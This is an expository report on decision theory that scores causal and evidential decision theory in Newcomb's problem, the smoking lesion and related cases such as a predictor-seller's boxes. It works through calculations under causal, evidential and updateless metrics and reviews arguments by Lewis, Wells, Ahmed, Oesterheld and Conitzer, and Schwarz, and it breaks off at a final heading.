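# Scoring causal and evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion: the causal, evidential and updateless metrics

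## The two problems and the two procedures being scored

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are the two standard accounts of how a rational agent should choose. Under both, the agent takes the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values she assigns to its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. The theories differ over which probability to use. In EDT it is the probability of the outcome given that she takes the option, while in CDT it is the probability that the option will bring the outcome about. The two are usually equal. Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion are the best-known cases where they differ, and after more than fifty years philosophers still disagree about which theory handles these cases better.

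Each theory amounts to a decision procedure, a rule that takes an agent's beliefs and preferences and returns a choice. The option the agent takes on one occasion is her act.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented Newcomb's problem in 1960, according to the chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, and Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 essay. An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record predicted her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the prediction was one-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change what is inside.

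*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses dollars to stand for utility, so an extra $1,000 matters as much to someone with a million dollars as to someone with nothing. The same convention applies below.

Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that his version had two opaque boxes and mentioned only "enormous confidence" in the predictor. They use 90% in their own calculations, and the textbook chapter uses 95%. This report uses 99%, the figure in Yudkowsky and Soares.

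An accuracy figure such as 99% is ambiguous. It could mean that 99% of the forecasts come true, or that the predictor is right about 99% of the people who make each choice. Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with a proof that the first does not entail the second. The second does not entail the first either. Suppose 10,000 people play and only 100 of them take one box. A predictor who is right about 99% of each group correctly forecasts one-boxing for 99 of the 100 one-boxers and wrongly forecasts it for 99 of the 9,900 two-boxers, so half of the one-boxing forecasts are wrong. Newcomb's problem needs the second kind of accuracy, where the opaque box is full with probability 0.99 given one-boxing and empty with probability 0.99 given two-boxing. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state the two conditions separately in this way.

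The last number is the prior probability that the opaque box is full, before anyone knows what the agent will choose. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) sets it at 0.5, and the calculations below use the same value. With an even prior, the two readings of "99% accurate" agree, and one-boxing and two-boxing are equally probable beforehand.

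### The smoking lesion

In the 1950s, as the public learned that smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers, tobacco companies promoted the idea that smoking might be harmless and that a gene might cause both the desire to smoke and cancer. Schmidtz and Wright discuss this idea as the Fisher smoking hypothesis. It is false, but philosophers kept it as a thought experiment.

Yudkowsky and Soares trace the smoking lesion problem to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. They describe an imaginary world in which an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of its carriers a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking has no effect on it. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion, cannot do anything about it, and has to decide whether to smoke.

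Smoking is worth 1,000 to her, again as in Yudkowsky and Soares. They add 1,000,000 for not dying of cancer, while this report subtracts 1,000,000 for cancer, which lowers every outcome by the same amount and leaves every comparison unchanged. They don't say how common the lesion is or how many smokers carry it, so the remaining numbers are illustrative. Half the population has the lesion, as do 90% of smokers and 10% of abstainers. Out of 1,000 people, 500 smoke, and 450 of those have the lesion. The other 500 abstain, and 50 of those have it. On average, 446 of the smokers (89.2%) and 54 of the abstainers (10.8%) get cancer.

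The table gives the payoffs of both problems.

| Act | If the hidden fact is good | If the hidden fact is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 (box full) | 0 (box empty) |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 (box full) | 1,000 (box empty) |
| Abstain | 0 (no cancer) | −1,000,000 (cancer) |
| Smoke | 1,000 (no cancer) | −999,000 (cancer) |

Other problems share the smoking lesion's structure but have less misleading subject matter. Everitt and colleagues replace the lesion with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats, because everyone now knows that smoking causes lung cancer. Their agent must decide whether to pet a kitten when half the population carries the parasite and 80% of carriers, but only 20% of healthy people, would pet it. Nozick described a similar case in 1969. Joe knows that either Stu or Tom is his father. Stu died of an inheritable disease that is linked to a genetic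 tendency toward academic work. Joe would like to be an academic, but reasons that choosing athletics makes it less likely that he is Stu's son. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis.

### The causal graph of each problem

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. In Newcomb's problem, the graph starts with the agent's predisposition, which is her state of mind before the prediction. Arrows run from the predisposition to her act and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box. The act and the contents determine the payoff.

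The graph of the smoking lesion starts with the lesion, which has one arrow to smoking and one to cancer. Smoking and cancer together determine the payoff. Neither this graph nor the one for Newcomb's problem has an arrow from the act to the thing worth a million. The two are correlated only because of a common cause, a factor that influences both.

The graphs are so similar that renaming the parts of the first problem turns it into the second, an observation Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A disposition to two-box becomes the lesion, a forecast of two-boxing becomes cancer, and two-boxing becomes smoking. With the numbers above, the match is a little inexact, because smoking is less strongly correlated with cancer than two-boxing is with an empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares also think the graphs omit an important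 difference, which is that the predictor uses a model of how the agent reasons and the lesion does not.

### Conditioning and intervening

Falling air pressure makes a barometer's needle drop and also brings rain. Suppose that out of 100 days, the needle is low on 35, and it rains on 28 of those days and on 2 of the other 65. Someone who sees a low needle should expect rain with probability 28/35, or 0.8. If she instead pushes the needle down with her finger, its position no longer indicates the air pressure, and the probability of rain remains 0.3, the rate across all 100 days.

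Conditioning means seeing that the needle is low and updating on it, which gives P(rain | needle low). Intervening means pushing the needle down, which gives P(rain | do(needle low)). An intervention sets a variable from outside, which cuts its links to its own causes and leaves the rest of the causal model unchanged. Everitt and colleagues explain that, in the graph, this means ignoring all the arrows into the variable.

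For a single decision they write the difference in two lines. Let *a* be the act, *e* the outcome, and *s* the hidden state, meaning the fact that the agent cannot see and that goes with both (the contents of the box, or the lesion):

P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

The two procedures differ only in the last factor, the probability of the hidden state. Conditioning uses its probability among people who act this way, while intervening uses its overall probability. In Newcomb's problem, the probability that the opaque box is full is 0.01 conditional on two-boxing, but stays at 0.5 under an intervention that makes the agent two-box. In the smoking lesion, the probability that a smoker has the lesion is 0.9 under conditioning and 0.5 under intervention.

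Ordinary language has a similar distinction. The textbook chapter uses the example of Nazi Germany having nuclear weapons in 1944. If Germany did have them, something must have stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, because we know he never did. If Germany had had them, he would probably have used them and might have won the war. In the first case we add a fact to what we already believe, much as we do in conditioning, whereas in the second we change one event and follow its consequences forward.

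The distinction makes no difference when the act itself produces the correlation. In an example from the same chapter, a student is 90% confident of passing an exam if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. If studying is what raises her chance of passing, that chance is still 90% when someone forces her to study.

### What each procedure chooses

Write U for utility and A for the act. The two procedures are then:

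EDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E[U | A = a]

CDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E[U | do(A = a)]

The first quantity is the average utility among the cases in which someone takes *a*. The second is the average utility when an intervention sets the act to *a*.

A CDT agent takes both boxes because the opaque box has the same chance of being full whichever act she considers, and the second box adds 1,000. She also smokes, because the chance of cancer is the same either way and smoking adds 1,000. The prior of 0.5 does not affect these choices, since the extra 1,000 is there whatever the prior. It affects only her expected payoff. It is also a prior for someone who does not yet know what the agent will choose. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an agent clever enough to follow CDT's reasoning can foresee that she will two-box, and should expect an empty box.

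An EDT agent takes one box, because the million is there for 99% of one-boxers and only 1% of two-boxers, and a sure 1,000 is far too little to make up the difference. She also abstains from smoking, since 89.2% of smokers get cancer and 10.8% of abstainers do. Standard EDT implies this, although some of its defenders hold that an EDT agent who noticed her own craving would smoke. Nobody can condition on an act of probability zero, so an EDT agent who was already certain of two-boxing could not evaluate one-boxing. This difficulty does not arise when both acts are equally likely.

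Schmidtz and Wright show that the same situation can be described by two payoff tables, only one of which has a dominant option. If the columns are "the predictor forecast one-boxing" and "the predictor forecast two-boxing", two-boxing is better by 1,000 in each column and therefore dominates. If the columns are instead "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong", one-boxing pays 1,000,000 in the first and nothing in the second, while two-boxing pays 1,000 and 1,001,000. Neither option dominates, and the first column has probability 0.99 whatever the agent does. The textbook chapter traces the disagreement between the theories to what each requires of the columns. CDT requires facts that the act does not influence, and the forecast qualifies. EDT requires facts whose probability is the same given either act, which rules out the forecast but allows "right" and "wrong".

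### What it takes to do better

Yudkowsky and Soares compare agents by the utility they could expect on average if they faced a problem repeatedly, and hold that the most successful agent would take one box and smoke. Everitt and colleagues ask which procedure wins, meaning which gets the most utility. They say one-boxing wins in Newcomb's problem because one-boxers end up richer, and petting the kitten wins in the parasite problem because it yields more utility. Yet by their own figures, people who pet the kitten average −7 and people who leave it alone average −2. Belonging to the group that does better on average therefore cannot be what winning means in both problems. Defenders of two-boxing distrust that average anyway. The textbook chapter supports their view with the analogy that business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but the ticket did not make them rich.

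So the claim that one procedure does better than another is incomplete until we specify which cases to average over and what stays fixed while the act varies. A metric specifies both and gives each procedure a score in a given problem. The causal metric scores a procedure by E[U | do(A = a)], where *a* is the act it chooses, so the probabilities of the box's contents and of the lesion stay at their prior values whatever the act. The evidential metric uses E[U | A = a], the average utility among the cases in which someone takes that act, whatever explains the link between act and outcome. The updateless metric uses the expected utility of setting the agent's policy to the one the procedure yields, before any prediction or observation, calculated from her beliefs at that time. A policy is a plan for what to do after each possible observation. Neither problem gives the agent anything to observe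 (a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes does), so a policy here is just an act chosen in advance.

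## The causal metric: scoring a choice by what it brings about

A procedure's causal score, E[U | do(A = a)], is the average utility of the act it chooses across the possible hidden facts, weighted by each fact's prior probability.

### The scores in both problems

In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is full with probability 0.5 whichever act the intervention sets:

One-boxing: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000

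Two-boxing: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

CDT therefore scores 501,000 and EDT scores 500,000.

The smoking lesion needs one more step, because the payoff depends on cancer and not directly on the lesion. The overall probability of cancer is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, and it stays there whether the intervention makes the agent smoke or abstain:

Abstaining: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1,000,000) = −500,000

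Smoking: 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × (−999,000) = −499,000

CDT leads by 1,000 again, and would with any other prior. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, derives the scores for Newcomb's problem. If *p* is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing scores 1,000,000*p* and two-boxing scores 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Similarly, in the smoking lesion, if *c* is the overall probability of cancer, abstaining scores −1,000,000*c* and smoking scores −1,000,000*c* + 1,000.

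| Prior | EDT's act | CDT's act | CDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box full: 0.01 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| Box full: 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 1,000 |
| Box full: 0.99 | 990,000 | 991,000 | 1,000 |
| Lesion: 0.1 | −108,000 | −107,000 | 1,000 |
| Lesion: 0.5 | −500,000 | −499,000 | 1,000 |
| Lesion: 0.9 | −892,000 | −891,000 | 1,000 |

The causal scores do not depend on the predictor's accuracy. If the box is full half the time, a predictor who is right about 99% of people produces the same scores as one who tosses a coin. Similarly, the scores in the smoking lesion do not depend on the share of smokers who carry the lesion.

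The causal metric compares the two acts only within a row, at the same prior. Comparing one-boxing at a prior of 0.99 with two-boxing at a prior of 0.01 would instead give 990,000 against 11,000 and rank EDT far ahead. Much of the argument about the causal metric is over whether that diagonal comparison is fair.

### Why causalists keep the same box in front of both choosers

Gibbard and Harper start from the idea that someone facing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. Kment explains that causalists usually answer by imagining a world whose history matches the actual one until the act or just before it. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box would therefore have the same contents whichever act the agent chose. The later versions of CDT by David Lewis and James Joyce also cover cases in which no single outcome would follow from an act, but they agree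 with Gibbard and Harper's version about Newcomb's problem.

One-boxers reply that they are the ones who end up with the million. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis answers on behalf of two-boxers that "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million." By the time they chose, the opaque box was empty, and they could only decide whether to take the thousand. He concludes that the riches were reserved for the irrational. He also prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" one-boxing, to avoid implying that the choice causes the reward. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) summarise Joyce's version of the reply as saying that CDT makes the best of the agent's situation, which includes whatever is already in the box.

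The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* supports the same conclusion with an imaginary friend who helped to prepare the boxes. She knows what is in the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice would be better. She will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent can follow the advice without seeing the signal. Kment describes a version, adapted from Nozick, in which the advice comes from the agent's own better-informed self. The argument also applies to the smoking lesion, since a doctor who had seen a scan of the agent's arteries would know that smoking adds 1,000 whatever the scan shows.

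All of this supports the ranking within each row of the table. Causalists need a further argument, usually one about opportunity, to show that the diagonal comparison is unfair.

### The demand for equal opportunities

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, develops a reply that he traces to Gibbard and Harper. His game Bluecomb has the same boxes and sums as Newcomb's problem, but an observer fills the opaque box for people she judges to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and nearly always collects $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and nearly always collects $1,000. Blue is far richer but throws away $1,000 a month, and Green could not have done better. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is the same, with a feature of the agent's brain in place of eye colour.

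Wells holds that average winnings are evidence of rationality only when the people being compared had an equal opportunity to succeed. In his Coin Toss game, a fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and the player can pay $3,000 for the box or take it for free. Players who pay lose $2,000 on average, while those who take it for free gain $1,000. This difference reflects their choices, since everyone faces the same odds.

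But what has to be equal? Wells says it is the circumstance in which the agent chooses, and he defines a circumstance as what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis. This is a complete statement of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. In Newcomb's problem there are two of them, one for a full box and one for an empty box. To equalise opportunities is to give every agent the same chance of being in each circumstance. Write K for a circumstance and u(AK) for the value of doing A in it. An agent's average is then

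U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(AK)

Wells gives this formula in his appendix as the definition of causal expected value, and in Newcomb's problem and the lesion it is the causal metric. On this definition, the demand for equal opportunities restates the causal metric and gives no separate reason to adopt it. Wells makes the same fair complaint about the other side's premise that rational agents maximise expected return, because "expected return" there just means evidential expected value.

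Opportunity can also be defined in other ways. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, imagines Jones choosing between two buttons, M and O. Pressing O pays $1,000. A chip in Jones's brain detects a pattern that always appears shortly before anyone chooses M. Whenever the pattern appears, a man called Black arranges for Jones to receive $1,000,000 whichever button he presses. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M is one-boxing. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones still had an opportunity to get the million, because he could have pressed M, and Black had made sure that nobody could press M and miss the million.

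The claim about Black draws on Harry Frankfurt's examples in the free will debate, where a bystander who is ready to intervene removes a person's alternatives even though he never has to act. Ahmed concludes only that anyone who accepts that Black removes alternatives in those examples cannot also say that two-boxers had no opportunity to get rich. A causalist can avoid this conclusion by defining opportunity more narrowly, so that Jones had the opportunity only if he would have got the million by choosing differently, with everything his choice does not cause held fixed. Ahmed concedes that Jones had no opportunity in this sense. But this definition restates the do-operator, so it cannot independently show that the do-operator makes the comparison fair.

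Lewis had reached a similar result in 1981. He wanted both sides to agree that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be, but he decided that the obvious argument for this fails. If the predictor promises a million for whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standards, and the agent believes the promise, then that choice is excellent evidence of a million. This makes the choice rational by EDT's standards, which contradicts the setup. One-boxers can consistently deny that the predictor rewarded irrationality, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

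Wells believes he can break it with a game in which a coin equalises the opportunities. He adds a predictor and a light to the Coin Toss. The predictor forecasts whether the player will pay for the box. If the box holds the check and she forecast that the player would take it for free, she turns the light on. If the box holds the invoice and she forecast that the player would pay, she turns the light off. Otherwise she tosses a coin. The player can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

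With a 99% accurate predictor, an EDT agent who sees the light on values paying for the box at about $2,900 and taking it for free at about $2,700. If she sees the light off, she values them at about −$3,700 and −$3,900, so she would pay in either case. Before looking, though, she values paying at −$2,000 and taking the box for free at $1,000. She therefore spends $2,000 to keep herself from looking, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average.

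The abstract of *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* disputes this result, claiming that Wells's example can be turned into four different decision problems and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in all of them. Even if Wells is right about his game, the result does not transfer easily to Newcomb's problem. A fair coin gives both of his players the same chance of the check whether we condition or intervene, but the chances of a full box in Newcomb's problem are equal only if we intervene.

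### Which prior is the fair one?

Keeping the prior fixed raises another difficulty, which doesn't show up in the two main problems. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents it in a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe proposes comparing their winnings over a long run in which each hidden state comes up with a frequency equal to its unconditional probability. Erica points out that the more likely the player is to take both boxes, the lower the unconditional probability that the million is there. In Newcomb's problem this doesn't change Chloe's conclusion, because two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 at every prior.

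Then Erica brings up a game with a black door and a white door. A predictor who is 80% reliable has left $100 behind the door she expects the player not to choose. A player about to choose black should value black at $20 and white at $80, but if the player switches to white, the values switch too. If the money is equally likely to be behind either door, each door is worth $50 under an intervention, yet players this predictable collect only $20 on average. Chloe tries several ways of defining one long run that would be fair to both players, and eventually gives up.

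She keeps the idea that a choice should get credit only for the wealth it creates. She measures this by subtracting what the alternative would have paid in the same circumstances. Two-boxing then creates $1,000 and one-boxing destroys $1,000, which is the constant lead in the table above. Opening either door destroys $60, so she may choose either one.

The new standard can favor the choice that earns less. In another game, envelope Y always holds $20, and envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y and nothing otherwise. The predictor is 90% reliable. Taking X pays $10 on average, which is $10 less than Y would have paid. Taking Y pays $20 but gives up $70 on average, because X probably holds the $100. Chloe therefore has to take X, and on average she goes home with half as much as Erica, who takes Y. Chloe accepts this because she thinks some situations leave people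 poorer for being rational.

### An offer that CDT accepts and buyers lose on

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the door game into a purchase. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. The buyer and seller both believe the prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer has no source of randomness that the seller cannot predict.

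Suppose the buyer expects to buy something and considers the two boxes, B1 and B2, equally likely to be the seller's prediction. Each box then has a 0.5 chance of holding $3. The two expectations for buying B1 are:

E[U | do(buy B1)] = 0.5 × $3 − $1 = +$0.50

E[U | buy B1] = 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Declining is worth $0 on both calculations. Buying shows a gain if we use the probability the buyer gives to the box being full before she takes her own choice into account, and a loss if we use the probability that the box is full among people who buy it. In actual sales, buyers lose money on average. If 100 people each buy a box, they pay $100 in total, about 25 of them find $3, and the seller keeps about $25.

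Let p₀ be the buyer's probability that the seller predicted no purchase, in which case both boxes are full. Any other prediction leaves exactly one box full. Her probabilities that B1 is full and that B2 is full therefore add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. This means that whatever she believes beforehand, some box has a causal expected value at least $0.50 above its price, and a CDT agent buys it. Once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty and worth less than a dollar.

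In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer wins less than a one-boxer, but she pays nothing and can say that she never had a chance at the million. The buyer, by contrast, could have kept her dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that every decision theory does worse than some rival in a problem that rewards people simply for using the rival. They think voluntary losses are more serious, partly because anyone who can predict CDT agents has a financial reason to make them this offer.

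A causalist might object that the loss is only an expected one, and that how to calculate expectations is what is in dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier step that makes the loss certain. On Monday, after predicting the buyer's choice, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that she will buy a box on Tuesday if the sale goes ahead. On Monday she treats that purchase as an event to predict, and she expects to lose $0.25 on it. She therefore pays the $0.20, although she would have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

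### How causalists reply

The seller can profit even if her predictions are only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict a CDT buyer well enough. If she is right with probability 0.5 + ε, she makes money by filling the boxes with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 55% accuracy she could use $2.10. A buyer who thinks the boxes equally likely to be full expects to gain 5 cents, while the seller expects to make 5.5 cents. A coin helps only a buyer who tosses it, and a CDT agent never strictly prefers tossing a coin to choosing a box outright. The seller can also empty both boxes if she sees the buyer randomise. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program whose code the seller has read, she can predict its choice exactly.

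Another defence is that the offer is an unfair test, because CDT was never meant for cases like it. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, rejects the claim that CDT recommends buying. In his preferred version, an act must maximise expected utility given the agent's beliefs at the moment of choice. A buyer who has settled on B1 thinks it is probably empty and would rather have B2. If she settles on declining, she thinks both boxes are probably full and would rather buy. No option is stable, so she should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and does better than an EDT agent, who declines. If the seller can foresee it, there is no stable state at all. Schwarz says that declining then seems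 intuitively better than buying, but he could also understand the view that rationality gives no guidance here.

On his reply, CDT does not recommend the purchase, but the causal metric still does not rank the options clearly. With the even prior, either box scores $0.50 and declining scores $0. With the beliefs of someone who has settled on B1, B1 scores −$0.25 and B2 scores at least $1.25. Changing the prior changes which act scores highest, which never happens in Newcomb's problem or the lesion.

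The reason is that two-boxing and smoking are better by 1,000 in every possible state, while no option in the seller's offer is better in every state. The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* states the principle behind the simplest case for two-boxing, which is that you should never choose an act when you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. One-boxing violates this principle, but declining the seller's offer does not, because you cannot tell which purchase, if any, would have paid off.

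An agent can therefore keep two-boxing and refuse the offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard the offer as a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, but they describe a modified CDT that survives it. In this version, the buyer considers several priors, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is probably empty, and judges each act by the prior that is worst for it. Each box then looks worth less than a dollar, so she keeps her money. In Newcomb's problem she still takes both boxes, because two-boxing is worth 1,000 more than one-boxing on every prior she considers.

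## The evidential metric: scoring a choice by what it indicates

A procedure's evidential score, E[U | A = a], is the average utility among the cases in which someone takes the act the procedure chooses. An act can score well because it produces a good outcome or because it is a sign of one. Weirich (2015), reviewing Ahmed's defence of EDT, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, calls an act that promises good news "auspicious" and one that has good effects "efficacious". An auspicious act scores well on the evidential metric whether or not it is efficacious.

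### The scores in Newcomb's problem and the lesion

In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is full for 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers:

One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

In the smoking lesion, 10.8% of abstainers and 89.2% of smokers get cancer:

Abstaining: 0.892 × 0 + 0.108 × (−1,000,000) = −108,000

Smoking: 0.108 × 1,000 + 0.892 × (−999,000) = −891,000

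EDT therefore leads CDT by 979,000 in the first problem and by 783,000 in the second.

The evidential scores depend on the predictor's accuracy and not on the prior, the reverse of the causal scores. Suppose only one player in a hundred takes one box. The opaque box is then full for about 2% of all players, but it is full for 99% of the one-boxers, who still average 990,000.

EDT chooses the act with the highest E[U | A = a], which is the quantity this metric measures, so no procedure can beat it on a single choice if the scorer and the agent use the same probabilities. The size of EDT's lead still shows how much the correlation is worth. But the lead alone cannot show that EDT is the better theory, so its defenders must also argue that this average is the one to care about.

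### How weak a correlation is enough

If the predictor is right about a proportion *q* of the people who make each choice, one-boxing scores 1,000,000*q* and two-boxing scores 1,000,000(1 − *q*) + 1,000. The scores are equal when

2,000,000*q* = 1,001,000, so *q* = 0.5005

Below that accuracy, EDT takes both boxes, just as CDT does.

| Predictor's accuracy | One-boxing | Two-boxing | EDT's choice |
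|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | Both boxes |
| 0.5005 | 500,500 | 500,500 | Either |
| 0.6 | 600,000 | 401,000 | One box |
| 0.9 | 900,000 | 101,000 | One box |
| 0.99 | 990,000 | 11,000 | One box |

The threshold is so low because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the clear one. If the clear box held $100,000, the threshold would rise to 0.55.

The predictor need not be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. Lewis's general condition is that one-boxing scores higher when the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001. One-boxing would therefore still score higher if the predictor never missed a one-boxer but mistakenly rewarded 99.8% of two-boxers, since one-boxers would average 1,000,000 and two-boxers 999,000. Ahmed applies the condition to Jones and the two buttons. The chip always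 detects its pattern before anyone presses M, so EDT prefers M as long as the pattern appears before fewer than 99.9% of presses of O.

The calculation for the lesion has an extra step, because carriers get cancer 99% of the time and others 1% of the time. If the share of carriers among smokers exceeds the share among abstainers by *g*, the cancer rates differ by 0.98*g*. At a million per cancer, that difference outweighs the 1,000 from smoking when

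980,000*g* > 1,000, so *g* > 0.00102

If 50.1% of smokers and 49.9% of abstainers carried the lesion, an EDT agent would still abstain. She would smoke if the figures were 50.05% and 49.95%, a gap of 0.001, because the extra cancer risk would then lower her expected utility by only 980.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The best-known argument for EDT appeals directly to these averages. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, defend a version that Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out in four steps:

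1. One-boxers get more on average than two-boxers.
2. Anyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better.
4. CDT therefore commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that if everyone knows that the choice CDT calls irrational will do better on average, making that choice is rational.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because the winnings can be counted without a theory of causation. A hundred one-boxers win $99,000,000 in total, and a hundred two-boxers win $1,100,000. The evidential score also matches the buyers' losses in the seller's offer, where the causal score shows a gain.

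It is harder to show from these takings that EDT agents choose rationally. Wells thinks the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation. EDT agents end up richer than CDT agents, and the proposed explanation is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT does not. This version does not simply assume that rational agents maximise evidential expected value, but it fails if something else explains the gap better, as seems to be the case in the smoking lesion.

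### The same argument about smoking

Smokers average −891,000 and abstainers −108,000, and everyone can see this. Abstaining therefore foreseeably does better, but CDT commits the agent to smoking. This argument has the same form as the one for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so if the averages are a reason to take one box, they are also a reason to abstain.

A defender of the argument could accept this conclusion. But many people who find one-boxing attractive do not want to give up a harmless pleasure because of what it indicates about their arteries. Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour one-boxing and smoking, cannot justify both choices by the group averages. The blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* explains that some philosophers turned to medical cases because they hoped intuitions would be clearer there than in Newcomb's problem, where they are divided. The forum post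 *What’s Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* defends plain EDT and doubts that the smoking lesion problem would count against it even if smoking were harmless.

Another response is that EDT never recommended abstaining. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that agents can feel the beliefs and desires that lead them to act, and that this feeling, the "tickle", already contains the evidence that the act would provide. Suppose that every carrier craves cigarettes, that only people with the craving smoke, and that nine in ten people with the craving do. Of the 1,000 people in the example, about 556 then feel the craving. They are the 500 smokers and 56 of the abstainers. Carriers make up 450 of those 500 smokers and 50 of those 56 abstainers, or 90% of each group. Someone who notices the craving in herself should therefore expect the same risk of cancer, 89.2%, whatever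 she does:

Abstaining, given the craving: −892,000

Smoking, given the craving: −891,000

Her craving is bad news, but smoking adds no more bad news to it, and EDT tells her to smoke.

This defence keeps the evidential metric but averages over people who know about themselves what the agent knows about herself, rather than over the whole population. EDT always required this, since an agent should use all her evidence. The analogy with rich airline passengers is therefore an objection to reading advice straight off population averages, but not to EDT. A traveller who knows her bank balance learns nothing about it from her ticket, and Schwarz points out in a blog post on Ahmed's book that no existing decision theory would recommend that she fly first class because first-class passengers tend to be rich.

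The tickle defence is a problem for the argument from riches. Eells applied it to Newcomb's problem too and concluded that EDT recommends two-boxing. If he is right, EDT agents end up as poor as CDT agents, and the argument gives no reason to prefer EDT. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think it unclear whether the defence works in Newcomb's problem. Someone who wants EDT to take one box and smoke has to say that the craving accounts for the whole link between lesion and smoking, while the predictor remains accurate even among people who feel the same inclination. Both claims could be true, but the usual descriptions of the two cases don't settle whether they are. The scores at the start of this section are for an agent who has no such evidence about herself.

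### Were the riches reserved for the irrational?

Lewis's reply that the riches were reserved for the irrational is an objection to the evidential metric. He doesn't dispute the scores, or that EDT does well by them. A two-boxer can agree that her act scores 11,000 and still deny that this number measures how well she chose.

The reply is persuasive in the smoking lesion. Abstainers are healthier because fewer of them have the lesion, and abstaining does nothing for their health. Wells explains the one-boxers' riches in the same way, by a feature of their brains. A one-boxer can answer that this feature matters to the predictor only as a sign of how someone will choose, whereas the lesion itself causes cancer. But the evidential metric uses only the strength of the correlation, so anyone who wants to treat the two problems differently on this ground needs another metric.

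Lewis's wording also assumes part of what he has to show, since calling one-boxers "the irrational" implies that two-boxing is right. His reply therefore gives an evidentialist no reason to reject the averages. Lewis acknowledged this standoff.

The standoff arises from the demand for equal opportunities. Both sides can agree that a fair comparison holds everything fixed except people's choices and whatever those choices make a difference to. If making a difference means causing, the contents of the opaque box must be the same for everyone compared, but they may differ if it means being evidence for something. Choosing between these readings already decides between CDT and EDT. This is an objection to the argument for the metric, and it leaves open whether the metric is the right one.

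Schwarz reaches the same conclusion by asking when two people face the same choice. Ahmed groups choices by the information the agent has when she chooses, so all players of Newcomb's problem are in the same group. Schwarz groups them by the facts outside the agent's control, so players with a full box and players with an empty one face different choices. He admits that he cannot justify his grouping without begging the question, and he thinks Ahmed can't either.

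### A bet on which EDT agents lose

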